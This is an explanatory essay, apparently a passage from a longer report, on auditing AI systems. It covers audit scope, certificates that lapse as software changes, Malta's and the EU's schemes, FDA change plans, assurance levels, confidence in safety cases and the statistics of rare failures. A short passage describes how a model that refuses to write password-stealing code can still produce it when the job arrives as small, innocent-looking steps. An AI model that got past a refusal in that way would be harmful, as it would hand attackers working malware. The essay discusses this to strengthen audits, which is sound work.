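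One problem is portfolio blindness, in which auditors miss risks in systems they didn't examine. An AI company typically has many models and systems, including research models, early versions for business partners and tools for its own staff. Auditors might correctly find that the company's public chatbot reliably refuses to help with cyberattacks, but never see a more dangerous internal version. The company's engineers might use that version with fewer restrictions and let it run commands on the company's servers.

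In configuration drift, the public uses the model that was audited, but in a different set-up. A chatbot's behaviour depends on its system prompt (the company's standing instructions), on filters that block certain questions and answers, and on the tools it can use, such as web search. An audit may cover a test version with a strict filter while the public uses a version with a looser one. Or the two versions may match on the day of the audit and differ a week later.

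Another problem is that parts that are safe separately can be dangerous together, which Brundage and colleagues call non-compositional safety. For example, a model might refuse to write a program that steals passwords, but still produce the whole program if other software sends it the job as a series of small, innocent-looking steps. An audit of the model alone could also make a company look worse than it is, because a model that looks alarming on its own may pose little risk inside a system with strong controls.

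The last error, boundary mismatch, concerns security. A company may protect its public service well, with passwords, limits on use and monitoring for abuse, but store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, on poorly guarded computers. An auditor who tests only the public service will probably conclude that security is good, but a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the service's filters. Such a theft is plausible, since at least two leading AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen.

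Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should treat the company as the most important unit. Auditors can still focus on one part of it, but they should explain how that part relates to the rest. This makes sense for judging whether a company might cause a catastrophe, because the risk may depend on its weakest part. It also demands a lot of auditors, who would have to understand the company's models, its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits of the kind they propose don't yet exist.

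A purchasing officer mainly needs to know whether the software will work at their hospital, and an audit of the whole company might not answer that. The X-ray company could be well run in every department and its software could still fail on the hospital's ageing machines, which only the hospital is responsible for. A test on a few hundred of the hospital's own images would be more useful.

### How an accurate finding becomes false

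Configuration drift can make the X-ray certificate inaccurate even if the model is unchanged. The software flags an image if its score is at least 0.50, and at that threshold it caught 190 of the 200 collapsed lungs in the audit. Three months later, several hospitals complain that it flags too many healthy patients, so the company raises the threshold to 0.60. If 12 of the 190 had scores between 0.50 and 0.60, the software would now catch only 178 of the 200 on the same images, or 89 per cent, and fail the scheme's test. An engineer can make the change in a minute, and the product may still be called version 3.2, the version named on the hospital's certificate.

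An auditor's findings can become false in more ways when software is built on a language model. Suppose the company adds an assistant that writes a short note explaining why each image was flagged. If somebody changes the prompt to ask for shorter notes, the assistant may start leaving out uncertainties. If somebody gives it access to the appointments system, a mistake that used to waste a minute of a radiologist's time could now lead it to cancel a patient's scan. The supplier may also replace the language model with a newer version that writes better on average but makes different mistakes.

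A finding can become false even if the software stays the same. The hospital may buy new X-ray machines, or the radiologists may get used to the software and stop checking the images it doesn't flag.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for Word, Excel and other office programs, shows how much can change between audits. It was first certified to ISO/IEC 42001 in March 2025, according to EY, a consultancy that worked on the project. Neowin's *Microsoft 365 Copilot clears AI security audit once again* reports that Copilot offered only OpenAI's models in 2025 but also offered Anthropic's by the 2026 audit. The certificate had also been extended to another product, Copilot Studio. Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes AI Security Audit Again With Zero Issues* reports Microsoft's statement that the 2026 review ended with no nonconformities and no suggestions for improvement.

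This isn't improper, because the certificate covers how Microsoft manages Copilot, and a company can manage a change of models well. But a customer who took the 2025 certificate as evidence that Copilot gave accurate answers would, a year later, have been relying on it for models added after the audit.

### Yearly visits

ISO's rules for management systems deal with change mainly through surveillance audits. A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier carries out a surveillance audit at least once in each of the first two years, then audits the whole system again in the third before renewing the certificate. According to NABCB's checklist, surveillance audits needn't cover the whole system, but they must review complaints, the company's internal audits and any changes.

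If the X-ray company raised its threshold in February and the auditors came in November, hospitals would have used the altered software for nine months. The auditors might ask who approved the change and discover that nobody had repeated the accuracy test, or they might sample other changes and never learn of this one.

Between visits, the company has to report anything that may affect its management system's ability to meet the standard. The examples in the rules are changes of ownership, key staff, addresses and scope of operations, and major changes to the management system and its processes. They don't include a new threshold, so the company could easily conclude that it needn't report one that makes the software miss twice as many collapsed lungs, though it would have to report a new head of engineering. The certifier can visit at short notice to investigate a complaint, but only after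 somebody notices the missed cases and complains.

### Malta's two types of audit

Malta had a national scheme for certifying AI systems several years before the EU's AI Act. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA), a regulator set up in 2018 mainly with blockchain technology in mind, later extended its certification to AI. *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues, 2021) describes how the scheme works. Three of its six authors held senior posts at MDIA. Certification is voluntary unless another authority demands it, as Malta's health authority did when it required an audit of the national COVID-19 tracing app.

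The scheme's draft guidelines for auditors (MDIA, 2018) define two types of audit. In a Type 1 audit, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the description of the system is fair and whether its controls are suitably designed. A Type 2 audit adds an opinion on whether the controls worked during a particular period. Suppose the X-ray company requires two people to approve any change to the threshold. A Type 1 auditor would judge whether the rule is sensible, and a Type 2 auditor would also check whether two people had approved each change during the period.

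A company normally has a Type 1 audit first. It needs another audit whenever the system changes materially, and every two years when it renews its certificate. The auditor compares the system's code with a "blueprint", in which the company describes what the system does, how it works and what its limits are. Part of the blueprint must be in plain English for users, and this description prevails in law if the system later behaves differently.

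The scheme also has safeguards for the time between audits. A "harness" monitors the system's inputs and outputs and deals with anything outside the limits stated in the blueprint. A "forensic node" records inputs and outputs as they occur. The company must also appoint a technical administrator, who can step in when the authorities or the law require it, for example by stopping the system or restoring an earlier model.

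This would give an investigator much better evidence than a yearly visit. With the forensic node, an auditor could see every score the X-ray software had produced and calculate what the new threshold had done. But the harness might not detect a problem. A score of 0.55 for a collapsed lung is a normal output, and so is a decision not to flag it. To detect the mistake, the harness would need the right answer, and if it had that, the hospital could use the harness instead of the software. Somebody also has to decide that a change is material before the extra audit takes place, and the people who know about the change usually work for the company.

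Malta now also has a graded scheme, MDIA's *Technology Assessment Recognition Framework*, with levels from 0 to 3. A company that assesses itself gets an "acknowledgment", the two middle levels lead to a "mark of credit", and only the highest level leads to certification. The different names should make it harder for a company to present a self-assessment as something more, if customers know what they mean.

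### Expiry and substantial modification in the EU

Under Article 44 of the EU's AI Act, a notified body's certificate lasts at most five years if the AI is part of a regulated product, like the X-ray software, and four years if it is a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The notified body can extend the certificate after reassessing the system. If it finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline.

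Five years is a long time in AI, so the Act also requires a new assessment if somebody substantially modifies a high-risk system. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or changes its intended purpose.

Whether the new threshold would count is debatable. The Act sets no figure for accuracy, so the company could argue that 89 per cent is still appropriate and that compliance is unaffected. A notified body might disagree, but only if it heard about the change. Medical-device law has its own rules on reporting changes, which might require the company to report this one.

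Small changes are harder to deal with. If each of five updates lowers the software's accuracy by one percentage point, accuracy will fall from 95 per cent to 90, yet the company may honestly consider none of the updates substantial. Providers that assess their own systems, as most makers of hiring software can, have no certificate to expire, and they are also the first to judge whether a modification is substantial.

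A new X-ray machine at the hospital doesn't modify the software either. The Act does require providers of high-risk systems to monitor how they perform after sale, which could reveal the problem if hospitals send back the right data. A radiologist who finds a collapsed lung at the bottom of the queue will treat the patient but may not think to tell the software company.

### Approving changes in advance

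The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, lets companies request approval of a device and of future changes to it at the same time. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve such changes in advance, and two years later the agency published final guidance for AI-enabled devices. The FDA grants permission rather than a certificate, but like certifying bodies, it has to deal with software that changes after it has been examined.

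The company submits a predetermined change control plan to the FDA, describing the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and the benefits and risks it expects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Similarly, under the AI Act, if a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented for the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

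The X-ray company might propose to retrain its model every six months on images from more kinds of machine. It would promise to release a new version only if that version flagged at least 190 of 200 collapsed lungs in images not used for training. The plan could also allow changes to the threshold, subject to the same test. The engineer who wanted to raise the threshold to 0.60 would then have had to run the test, and would have seen the software fail.

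This is the only arrangement described so far that is designed to catch the problem before the altered software reaches patients. It depends on the company's honesty and the quality of the test, because the FDA does not examine each new version before release. A company can also pass by chance if it tests enough versions. Software that really catches 93 per cent of collapsed lungs has about a one in six chance of catching at least 190 in a sample of 200. If the company develops four such versions and tests each on a fresh sample, there is about a one in two chance that at least one will pass. A careful plan would therefore limit the number of attempts or require a larger sample.

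The plan can't cover changes that nobody anticipated, such as adding the assistant that writes notes. If such a change is significant, the company has to go back to the FDA, which is slower but lets someone outside the company review it.

### Certificates that lapse

Brundage and colleagues propose that findings should lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true. Each certificate would specify the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers get access. It would also define which changes are big enough to matter. After such a change, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until someone had reviewed it.

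Under one proposal, how often auditors check something would depend on how quickly it can change. A company's safety culture and the way its managers make decisions change slowly, so a thorough examination once or twice a year may be enough. New releases and serious incidents would each prompt a separate review, and automated monitoring would cover settings that can change at any moment.

The X-ray certificate could state that it applies only while the threshold is 0.50. A small program could check the setting every hour and notify the certifier if it changed. For this problem, that would work better than waiting for an auditor's visit, and it would cost very little.

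It works because someone thought to list the threshold. If the certificate didn't mention the brightness adjustment, engineers could change that without triggering a warning. The certifier could list every setting to be safe, but then the certificate would lapse with each trivial update, and hospitals would soon learn to ignore the warnings. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large a change should trigger recertification. They also note that companies may update AI far more often than other regulated products, and that its behaviour may shift subtly or gradually.

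The hospital also has to find out about the lapse. A certifier can change the status on its website within minutes, but the purchasing officer may have printed the certificate two years ago and filed it. If the hospital does find out, it has to decide whether to keep using the software while the certificate is under review. Switching it off would return the unread X-rays to the order in which they arrived, which might be worse for patients than using software that catches 89 per cent of collapsed lungs.

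## Confidence: how sure an auditor can be

A finding can be in scope and up to date and still be wrong. An auditor's confidence should depend on the strength of the evidence, not on whether the finding is good news. Suppose one auditor reads all 300 complaints on the X-ray company's file and discovers that the company never answered 120 of them. Another reads only five and finds that the company handled them properly. The first auditor can be almost certain that the company handles complaints badly, but five complaints give the second little reason to think it handles them well.

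Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could likewise reach a high-assurance conclusion that an AI company's safeguards are very poor. Their examples are mostly favourable because they expect companies to get a chance to fix problems before the auditor publishes. Poor safeguards are also often easier to establish than good ones. An auditor who gets a chatbot to write working malware on the first afternoon knows that a safeguard has failed. Showing that nobody could get it to do so might take months, and some doubt would remain.

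*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares the auditor to a weather forecaster who predicts sun. If such forecasts are wrong one time in 20, the forecaster can be 95 per cent confident in this one. That figure measures how reliable the forecasting is, not the weather. A company can make a bold claim with less confidence or a modest claim with more. The X-ray software's score of 190 out of 200 supports "it catches at least 85 per cent" much better than "it catches at least 95 per cent", and statisticians can calculate how much better.

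### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants have been reporting how sure they are for much longer than AI auditors have, and their standards distinguish two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, an accountant collects enough evidence to give an opinion in positive terms, such as "In our opinion, the accounts give a fair picture." The standards treat this as a high level of assurance, but not as certainty. For limited assurance, the accountant does less work, often mainly asking questions and comparing figures, and reports in negative terms, such as "Nothing came to our attention that causes us to believe the accounts are wrong."

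How much a reader can learn from the negative wording depends on how much work the accountant did. The standards require enough work for the assurance to be meaningful, but that can range from slightly more than a token effort to slightly less than an audit. If an auditor of the X-ray company writes that nothing came to their attention about unanswered complaints, the hospital needs to know whether the auditor read 30 complaints or only asked the complaints manager.

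Lam and colleagues would include the label in reports on AI audits, but the label alone helps only readers who know that "limited" describes the auditor's work. Someone at the hospital could easily take "limited assurance" to mean that the software is only moderately safe.

### The audit risk model

To plan how much work to do, accountants use a formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

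Inherent risk is the chance that something has gone seriously wrong before anyone checks. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor also misses it. Audit risk is the chance of all three happening.

Suppose the X-ray company's auditor wants an audit risk of no more than 5 per cent for complaint handling. The auditor puts inherent risk at 0.8, because the company is small and busy, and control risk at 0.5, because a manager looks through the file now and then. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5 per cent. If "seriously wrong" means ten mishandled complaints out of 300, the earlier random sample of 30 is too small, and the auditor would have to read 56. If better checks at the company lowered control risk to 0.25, 39 would be enough.

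The 5 per cent is the share of all audited companies that wrongly receive a favourable report. The share of favourable reports that are wrong is higher. Of 100 companies like this one, 80 would mishandle complaints, and 40 of those would notice and put things right. The auditor would catch 35 of the remaining 40 and miss five. That would leave 65 companies with favourable reports, of which five, or one in 13, don't deserve them. A hospital that sees only favourable reports should therefore be less confident in them than the 5 per cent suggests.

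Nobody has measured the formula's inputs for AI. To measure inherent risk, researchers would need to know how often comparable systems turn out to have serious flaws, and it isn't clear which systems are comparable when companies replace their models so often. Control risk depends on how often companies' filters, reviews and release checks fail, and companies rarely publish those failure rates. To measure detection risk, somebody would have to give auditors systems with known flaws, perhaps planted, and count how many the auditors found. Even accountants, who have far more past cases to learn from, often rate these risks only as "high", "medium" or "low".

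Multiplying the three figures also works only if each one is estimated on the assumption that the earlier failures have happened. A company that handles complaints carelessly may also check them carelessly, and may keep such poor records that the auditor finds nothing. If the company is hiding something, a detection risk calculated from a random sample is of little use, because the worst complaints may be missing from the file the sample is drawn from.

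The formula can still help auditors decide where to look hardest. According to Lam and colleagues, the EU's rules for audits under the Digital Services Act list the same three risks and require auditors to analyse audit risk before choosing their methods. Auditors will have to rely on judgement for that analysis.

### Four levels for frontier AI companies

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop the most capable AI systems. At the higher levels, auditors take less on trust and can rule out more of the abstraction errors described earlier.

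| Level | Duration | What the auditor gets | Rough cost | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | The ability to query several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | January 2026 or earlier |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems, samples of training logs, full safety documents and interviews across departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
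| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data, relevant staff and internal messages about safety | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections of buildings and hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for the top two levels assume that somebody starts investing heavily soon.

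At AAL-1, the auditor largely takes the company's word. A typical conclusion, in the accountants' negative wording, would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Such an audit can reveal dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. It can miss abilities that take skill to draw out, staff who don't do what the documents describe, and any model the company didn't mention. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields wouldn't count this as an audit.

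An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly. For example, the auditor might repeat some of the company's tests, check that the model being audited is the one the public uses, and ask staff how they make decisions in practice. The auditor could then conclude that the company's test results were reproducible and that it followed its own procedure for releasing the model. This should expose negligence, cherry-picked results and rules that nobody follows. But the auditor still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the parts they sampled resemble the rest, so they could miss a secret training run.

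AAL-3 is meant to catch most deception. With continuous monitoring and a full account of how a company uses its computing power, auditors could state that the company had carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. They could still be fooled if somebody had tampered with the monitoring equipment, or if several organisations colluded. Brundage and colleagues say that a very sceptical person wouldn't rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes are very high.

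For such sceptics they propose AAL-4, which borrows from the verification of arms-control treaties. They suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement. The auditors would use evidence from the hardware and cryptographic records to determine whether a company had kept to agreed restrictions, even if it had tried to evade them. They could detect fairly small hidden training runs, but not an entirely new method of evasion or an unknown weakness in well-studied cryptography.

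The scale combines how sure the auditors are with how much of the company they examine. This suits its purpose of judging the risk from the whole company, but it can mislead people with a narrower question. An auditor who spent two weeks testing the X-ray software on 20,000 well-chosen images would know its accuracy very precisely, but the audit would resemble AAL-1 because the auditor had learned little about the company.

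Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an audit that claims AAL-2, though a company may have commissioned one privately. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* says that the AVERI think tank plans some pilot audits but isn't trying to become the auditor. The higher levels may also become harder to reach over time. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

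### Doubts about a safety case

At AAL-2 and above, the company's safety case is one of the main things an auditor examines. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The UK developed the approach for dangerous workplaces after a government committee found in the 1970s that detailed rules encouraged people to comply without thinking. It required operators to identify the hazards themselves and explain why their precautions were good enough. The defence, railway and offshore oil industries later adopted it.

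Barrett and colleagues work through part of a hypothetical safety case for an AI company. The company claims that if a new type of AI-assisted cyberattack appears, it will detect the attack and take its system offline within seven days. It supports this with three smaller claims:

- Its monitoring will detect any new type of attack within one day.
- It will revise its safety case within another five days.
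- If the revised case no longer shows that the system is safe, it will switch the system off within one more day.

The steps take seven days in total only if each one starts as soon as the previous one ends. Barrett and colleagues want companies to write down such linking assumptions, because otherwise a reviewer might not think to ask whether a weekend could delay the next step.

Suppose the company supports the last claim with a successful shutdown drill. A reviewer might doubt the evidence because, for instance, nobody properly recorded how long the drill took. Or the reviewer might accept the record but doubt the inference, because the staff knew it was a drill and might hesitate to switch off a profitable system in a real emergency. More drills of the same kind would help with the first doubt but not the second. The reviewer might also have direct evidence against the claim, such as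 a real shutdown that took three days.

Some doubts are very hard to resolve. The company can't test whether its system could carry out attacks that nobody has thought of, so it proposes to watch for such attacks after release. A reviewer may doubt that the monitoring will recognise an unfamiliar attack. To decide whether that doubt is tolerable, the company has to estimate how likely such an attack is and how much harm it could do, but it can't estimate either well because the attack is unfamiliar. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more effort into limiting the damage from surprises.

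Strong confidence can also rest on weak evidence. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes hypothetical software that assessors are about 98.5 per cent confident is correct before anyone tests it. The software passes its tests, and their confidence rises to 99.5 per cent. But the answer key the testers used wasn't very reliable, so faulty software would also have passed about a third of the time. The assessors' final confidence is therefore justified only if their initial confidence was. With a more thorough check on the specification behind the answer key, faulty software would pass only 13 per cent of the time. The figures are invented, but a real auditor can also ask how often a bad system would have produced the result they got.

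### Putting a number on confidence

Barrett and colleagues tried to combine all these doubts into one figure for the seven-day claim. For illustration, they assumed that the evidence made the three smaller claims 60, 90 and 80 per cent likely, and gave figures for the linking assumptions too. Multiplying all these figures together left about 20 per cent confidence in the claim as a whole.

They then worked backwards from a target of 95 per cent overall confidence. The argument has seven components, so if they are independent and each has probability *p*, overall confidence is *p*⁷, and *p* has to be about 99.3 per cent. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts instead, gives almost the same answer, because seven doubts of 0.7 per cent come to about 5 per cent. Few people could honestly claim to be 99.3 per cent sure of how staff will behave in an emergency, and this argument is only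 a small part of a safety case, so a complete one would need even more certainty about each component.

Both methods came from Bloomfield and Rushby, who no longer recommend them for general use. They now want assessors to consider how the supporting claims relate to one another. Suppose a programmer wants to show that a program contains no code that can never run. Testing leaves a 5 per cent doubt, and analysing the code leaves a 10 per cent doubt. If testing and analysis fail independently, the chance that both have missed something is 0.5 per cent, so confidence rises to 99.5 per cent. In the seven-day example, each step depends on the one before, so multiplication is still correct and confidence stays at about 22 per cent before allowing for delays between the steps.

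The choice of formula greatly affects the overall confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby show that three supporting claims with confidences of 90, 85 and 80 per cent can give anything from 55 to 99.7 per cent, depending on how the claims are related. The new method can also produce odd results. In the programming example, they multiply 99.5 per cent by 90 per cent, their confidence that the two methods are different enough, and get 89.5 per cent. That is less than the 95 per cent from testing alone, although the extra analysis can hardly have made the program worse.

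Graydon and Holloway (2016) had already raised broader objections in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. The two NASA researchers examined 12 techniques and found examples in which nine gave implausible results. One technique calculated confidence in a system's safety partly from confidence that its designers had listed all the hazards. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list from 99.9 to 0.1 per cent, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90 to 86 per cent.

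Another technique scored how well the evidence supported a claim of safety, on a scale from 0 to 1. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with 21 hazards. The system scored 0.765, even though the evidence on one hazard was mostly unfavourable. When they described 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the score fell to 0.079. A company using this technique could turn a failure into a pass by dividing its hazards into smaller ones.

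Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors should check the logic of an argument, and try to refute it, before calculating anything. An assessor who saw that a hazard was uncontrolled, or that the list of hazards was almost certainly incomplete, would reject the argument at that stage. This deals with the counterexamples but relies on the assessor to spot the problem. Graydon and Holloway also noted that nobody had reliable data on how strongly each kind of evidence supports each kind of claim, and they wanted experiments or historical studies showing that the numbers could be trusted. Bloomfield and Rushby offer worked examples instead.

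Most practitioners seem to be sceptical of quantitative methods. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases, of whom 13 viewed such methods negatively and one viewed them positively. In *Certus*, Diemert and Weber (2025) attribute the methods' limited adoption to problems including subjectivity and the difficulty of interpreting the results. They propose letting assessors describe their confidence in ordinary words, which a program then treats as overlapping ranges instead of exact figures.

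Describing confidence in words can also cause misunderstanding. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Bay of Pigs invasion, before which officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently. But figures can mislead too, and they also cite the Challenger space shuttle, whose managers relied on reassuring risk figures while engineers worried about how its seals would behave in the cold.

Barrett and colleagues hope to make the estimates less subjective by having language models play a panel of experts, so that others can repeat the exercise and see the reasoning. Repeatability is useful, but it doesn't make an estimate accurate. As Graydon and Holloway point out, a technique that always produced a rating of "medium" confidence would be perfectly repeatable.

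The two sides disagree less about how to use the numbers. Graydon and Holloway object to using them to decide whether to put a critical system into service. Bloomfield and Rushby use them mainly to compare arguments and decide where to do more work. One of their formulas shows how this could help an auditor. They multiply the risk if the argument is right by the chance that it is right, then add the risk if it is wrong multiplied by the chance that it is wrong.

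Say a company argues that its system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster each year. An auditor is 95 per cent confident in the argument, and thinks the chance would be one in a thousand if the argument were wrong. The overall risk is then about one in 20,000, nearly all of it from the 5 per cent chance that the argument is wrong. If the company argued for one in ten million instead, and the auditor were just as confident, the overall risk would barely change. If the auditor found enough evidence to become 99 per cent confident in the original argument, the overall risk would fall to about one in 90,000.

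## Demonstrated safety: what tests and proofs establish

The strongest evidence in the X-ray company's file is the test in which its software flagged 190 of 200 collapsed lungs. Software with a true catch rate of 85 per cent would have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of flagging that many, so the hospital can rule out a rate that low. But software with a true rate of 94 per cent, which is below the scheme's requirement, would pass about a third of the time. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, the result supports a catch rate of at least 91 per cent, but not 95 per cent. Stronger claims need more cases, and for some claims nobody could collect enough.

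### Stating the claim

"Safe" is too vague to test. Someone has to specify the harm, how often they would tolerate it, the cases covered, and how confident they want to be. A testable claim about the X-ray software might be: "We are 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 collapsed lungs on adults' X-rays from fixed machines in the hospitals that use it."

It matters a great deal which harm the claim measures. If it measured wrong answers on all images, and only 1 X-ray in 100 showed a collapsed lung, software that never flagged anything would be right 99 per cent of the time. If only misses count, software that flags every image gets a perfect score, so the scheme also needs a limit on false alarms. A miss doesn't always lead to a death, because a radiologist may still reach the image in time. Patients care more about deaths, but deaths are rarer than misses, so a tester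 would need far more cases to measure them.

### When the software misses nothing

A test with no failures is the simplest result to analyse. If the software misses a fraction *p* of collapsed lungs, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Software that misses 1 in 100 has a 61 per cent chance of catching 50 out of 50, so a perfect score on 50 cases is weak evidence that the software misses fewer than 1 in 100.

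For 95 per cent confidence, the tester wants to rule out every miss rate that would have produced a perfect score less than 5 per cent of the time. Call that 5 per cent α. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to α and solving for *p* gives the highest miss rate that the test can't rule out:

*p* = 1 − α^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so when *n* is large this is very close to 3/*n*. A hospital can use that shortcut to check a sales brochure. If the company reports a test on 50 collapsed lungs with none missed, the true miss rate could still be nearly 6 per cent.

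To show that the software misses fewer than 1 in 100 collapsed lungs, the tester needs 299 X-rays of collapsed lungs, and the software must catch them all. If it misses one, the test fails to show this, though a tester who planned from the start to allow one miss could use 473 cases instead. Showing that the software misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 cases with no misses. If 1 X-ray in 100 shows a collapsed lung, radiologists would have to label about 300,000 images to find that many.

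Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that, in classical statistics, the 95 per cent describes how hard the test is for a bad system to pass, not the chance that this system is good. If 20 companies submitted software that missed exactly 1 case in 100, at least one would probably pass the 299-case test and receive the same certificate as a safer system.

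### Failures too rare to test for

The same formula shows that testing alone cannot practically establish some claims. Engineers often want the chance that a critical aircraft system fails catastrophically to be below one in a billion per hour of flight. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand machines running in parallel.

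Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that measuring such reliability would take an impractical amount of testing. They also considered a popular alternative, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and the failures were independent, two would hardly ever fail together. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, and showing that the versions fail independently would take about as much testing as the method was meant to avoid.

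In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* considered an engineer who, before observing a system, treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After *T* hours without a failure, the chance that the system will run for another *t* hours without one is *T*/(*T* + *t*). A year without failure therefore gives even odds of a second such year. To be 99 per cent sure of the next year, the engineer would need to have seen 99 years without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini also looked at other evidence, including mathematical proofs and the records of similar software, and concluded that it couldn't make up for so large a shortfall in testing.

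Kalra and Paddock applied the argument to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study from RAND, a US research organisation. Americans drive nearly three trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on the country's roads in 2013, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher. This would take a hundred cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about 12 and a half years. Injuries are roughly 70 times as common as deaths, so the same comparison for injuries would require only about four million miles without an injury.

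Similar arithmetic applies to AI companies when the harm is rare and very serious. If a chatbot gave usable instructions for making a nerve agent in one conversation out of ten million, testers who tried a million typical conversations would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the public had 100 million conversations with it every day, it would give out the instructions about ten times a day.

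### What driverless cars have shown so far

Kalra and Paddock's total of 275 million miles now looks achievable. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, announced in September 2026 that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June. The cars drive millions of miles a week, so they probably passed 275 million in July.

Those miles included a fatal crash, however. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of vehicles in San Francisco, one of them an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. NBC Bay Area described it as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. The crash belongs in the comparison even though few people would blame the Waymo, because the human death rate also includes crashes that a careful driver couldn't have avoided. Counting one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim.

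Waymo hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone, so it doesn't publish one, but it has driven enough to compare less severe harm. Its cars had about three crashes involving a serious injury or a death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo's cars also had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone. The data come from legally required crash reports, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, insurer-funded researchers found a 68 per cent lower crash rate over about 50 million driverless miles.

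These are very strong results for the cases they cover, which are surface streets in five metropolitan areas with little snow. Waymo has driven too few miles on motorways for a comparison there. The total also combines many versions of the software, because dividing the miles between versions would leave too few for each. It shows that the company's cars, taken together, have been safer than human drivers, but a certifier asked to approve next month's version would still need a reason to think it was at least as safe as the earlier ones.

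An average can also hide an increased risk to a particular group. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a specialist mailing list, the safety engineer Philip Koopman warns about "risk hot-spots", such as a technology that shifts risk from one group of people to another. Waymo's figures are reassuring about one such shift, since its crashes that injure pedestrians are down by 93 per cent. But a company could halve total deaths while doubling those among, say, wheelchair users.

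### Counting what is known before the test

The zero-failure calculation uses only the test results. This seems wasteful, because anyone who puts a car on the road already has some reason to think it will stop at red lights. Researchers building on Littlewood and Strigini's work have therefore tried to combine test results with earlier evidence.

In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and updates those probabilities as results come in. Few assessors could honestly give a probability for every possible rate. If they choose a convenient mathematical curve instead, its shape can largely determine the answer when there are few or no failures.

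Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires the assessor to state only a belief that they can defend, such as "I am 90 per cent sure that this software misses no more than 1 in 1,000 collapsed lungs." Infinitely many sets of more detailed beliefs are consistent with that statement. The method finds the least favourable set and works out what somebody who held it could conclude from the test.

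Suppose the X-ray assessor wants to be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is no higher than 1 in 100. After a perfect test, the least favourable beliefs put a 90 per cent chance on a miss rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 and a 10 per cent chance on one just above 1 in 100. The assessor's confidence after *n* cases is then:

0.9 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ)

The assessor's confidence reaches 95 per cent after 83 cases, compared with 299 in the classical calculation. But if the assessor starts out only 10 per cent sure, the number rises to 569. Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for cars. With 90 per cent prior confidence that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver, it must drive 69 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe as one, and with 10 per cent prior confidence it must drive 476 million.

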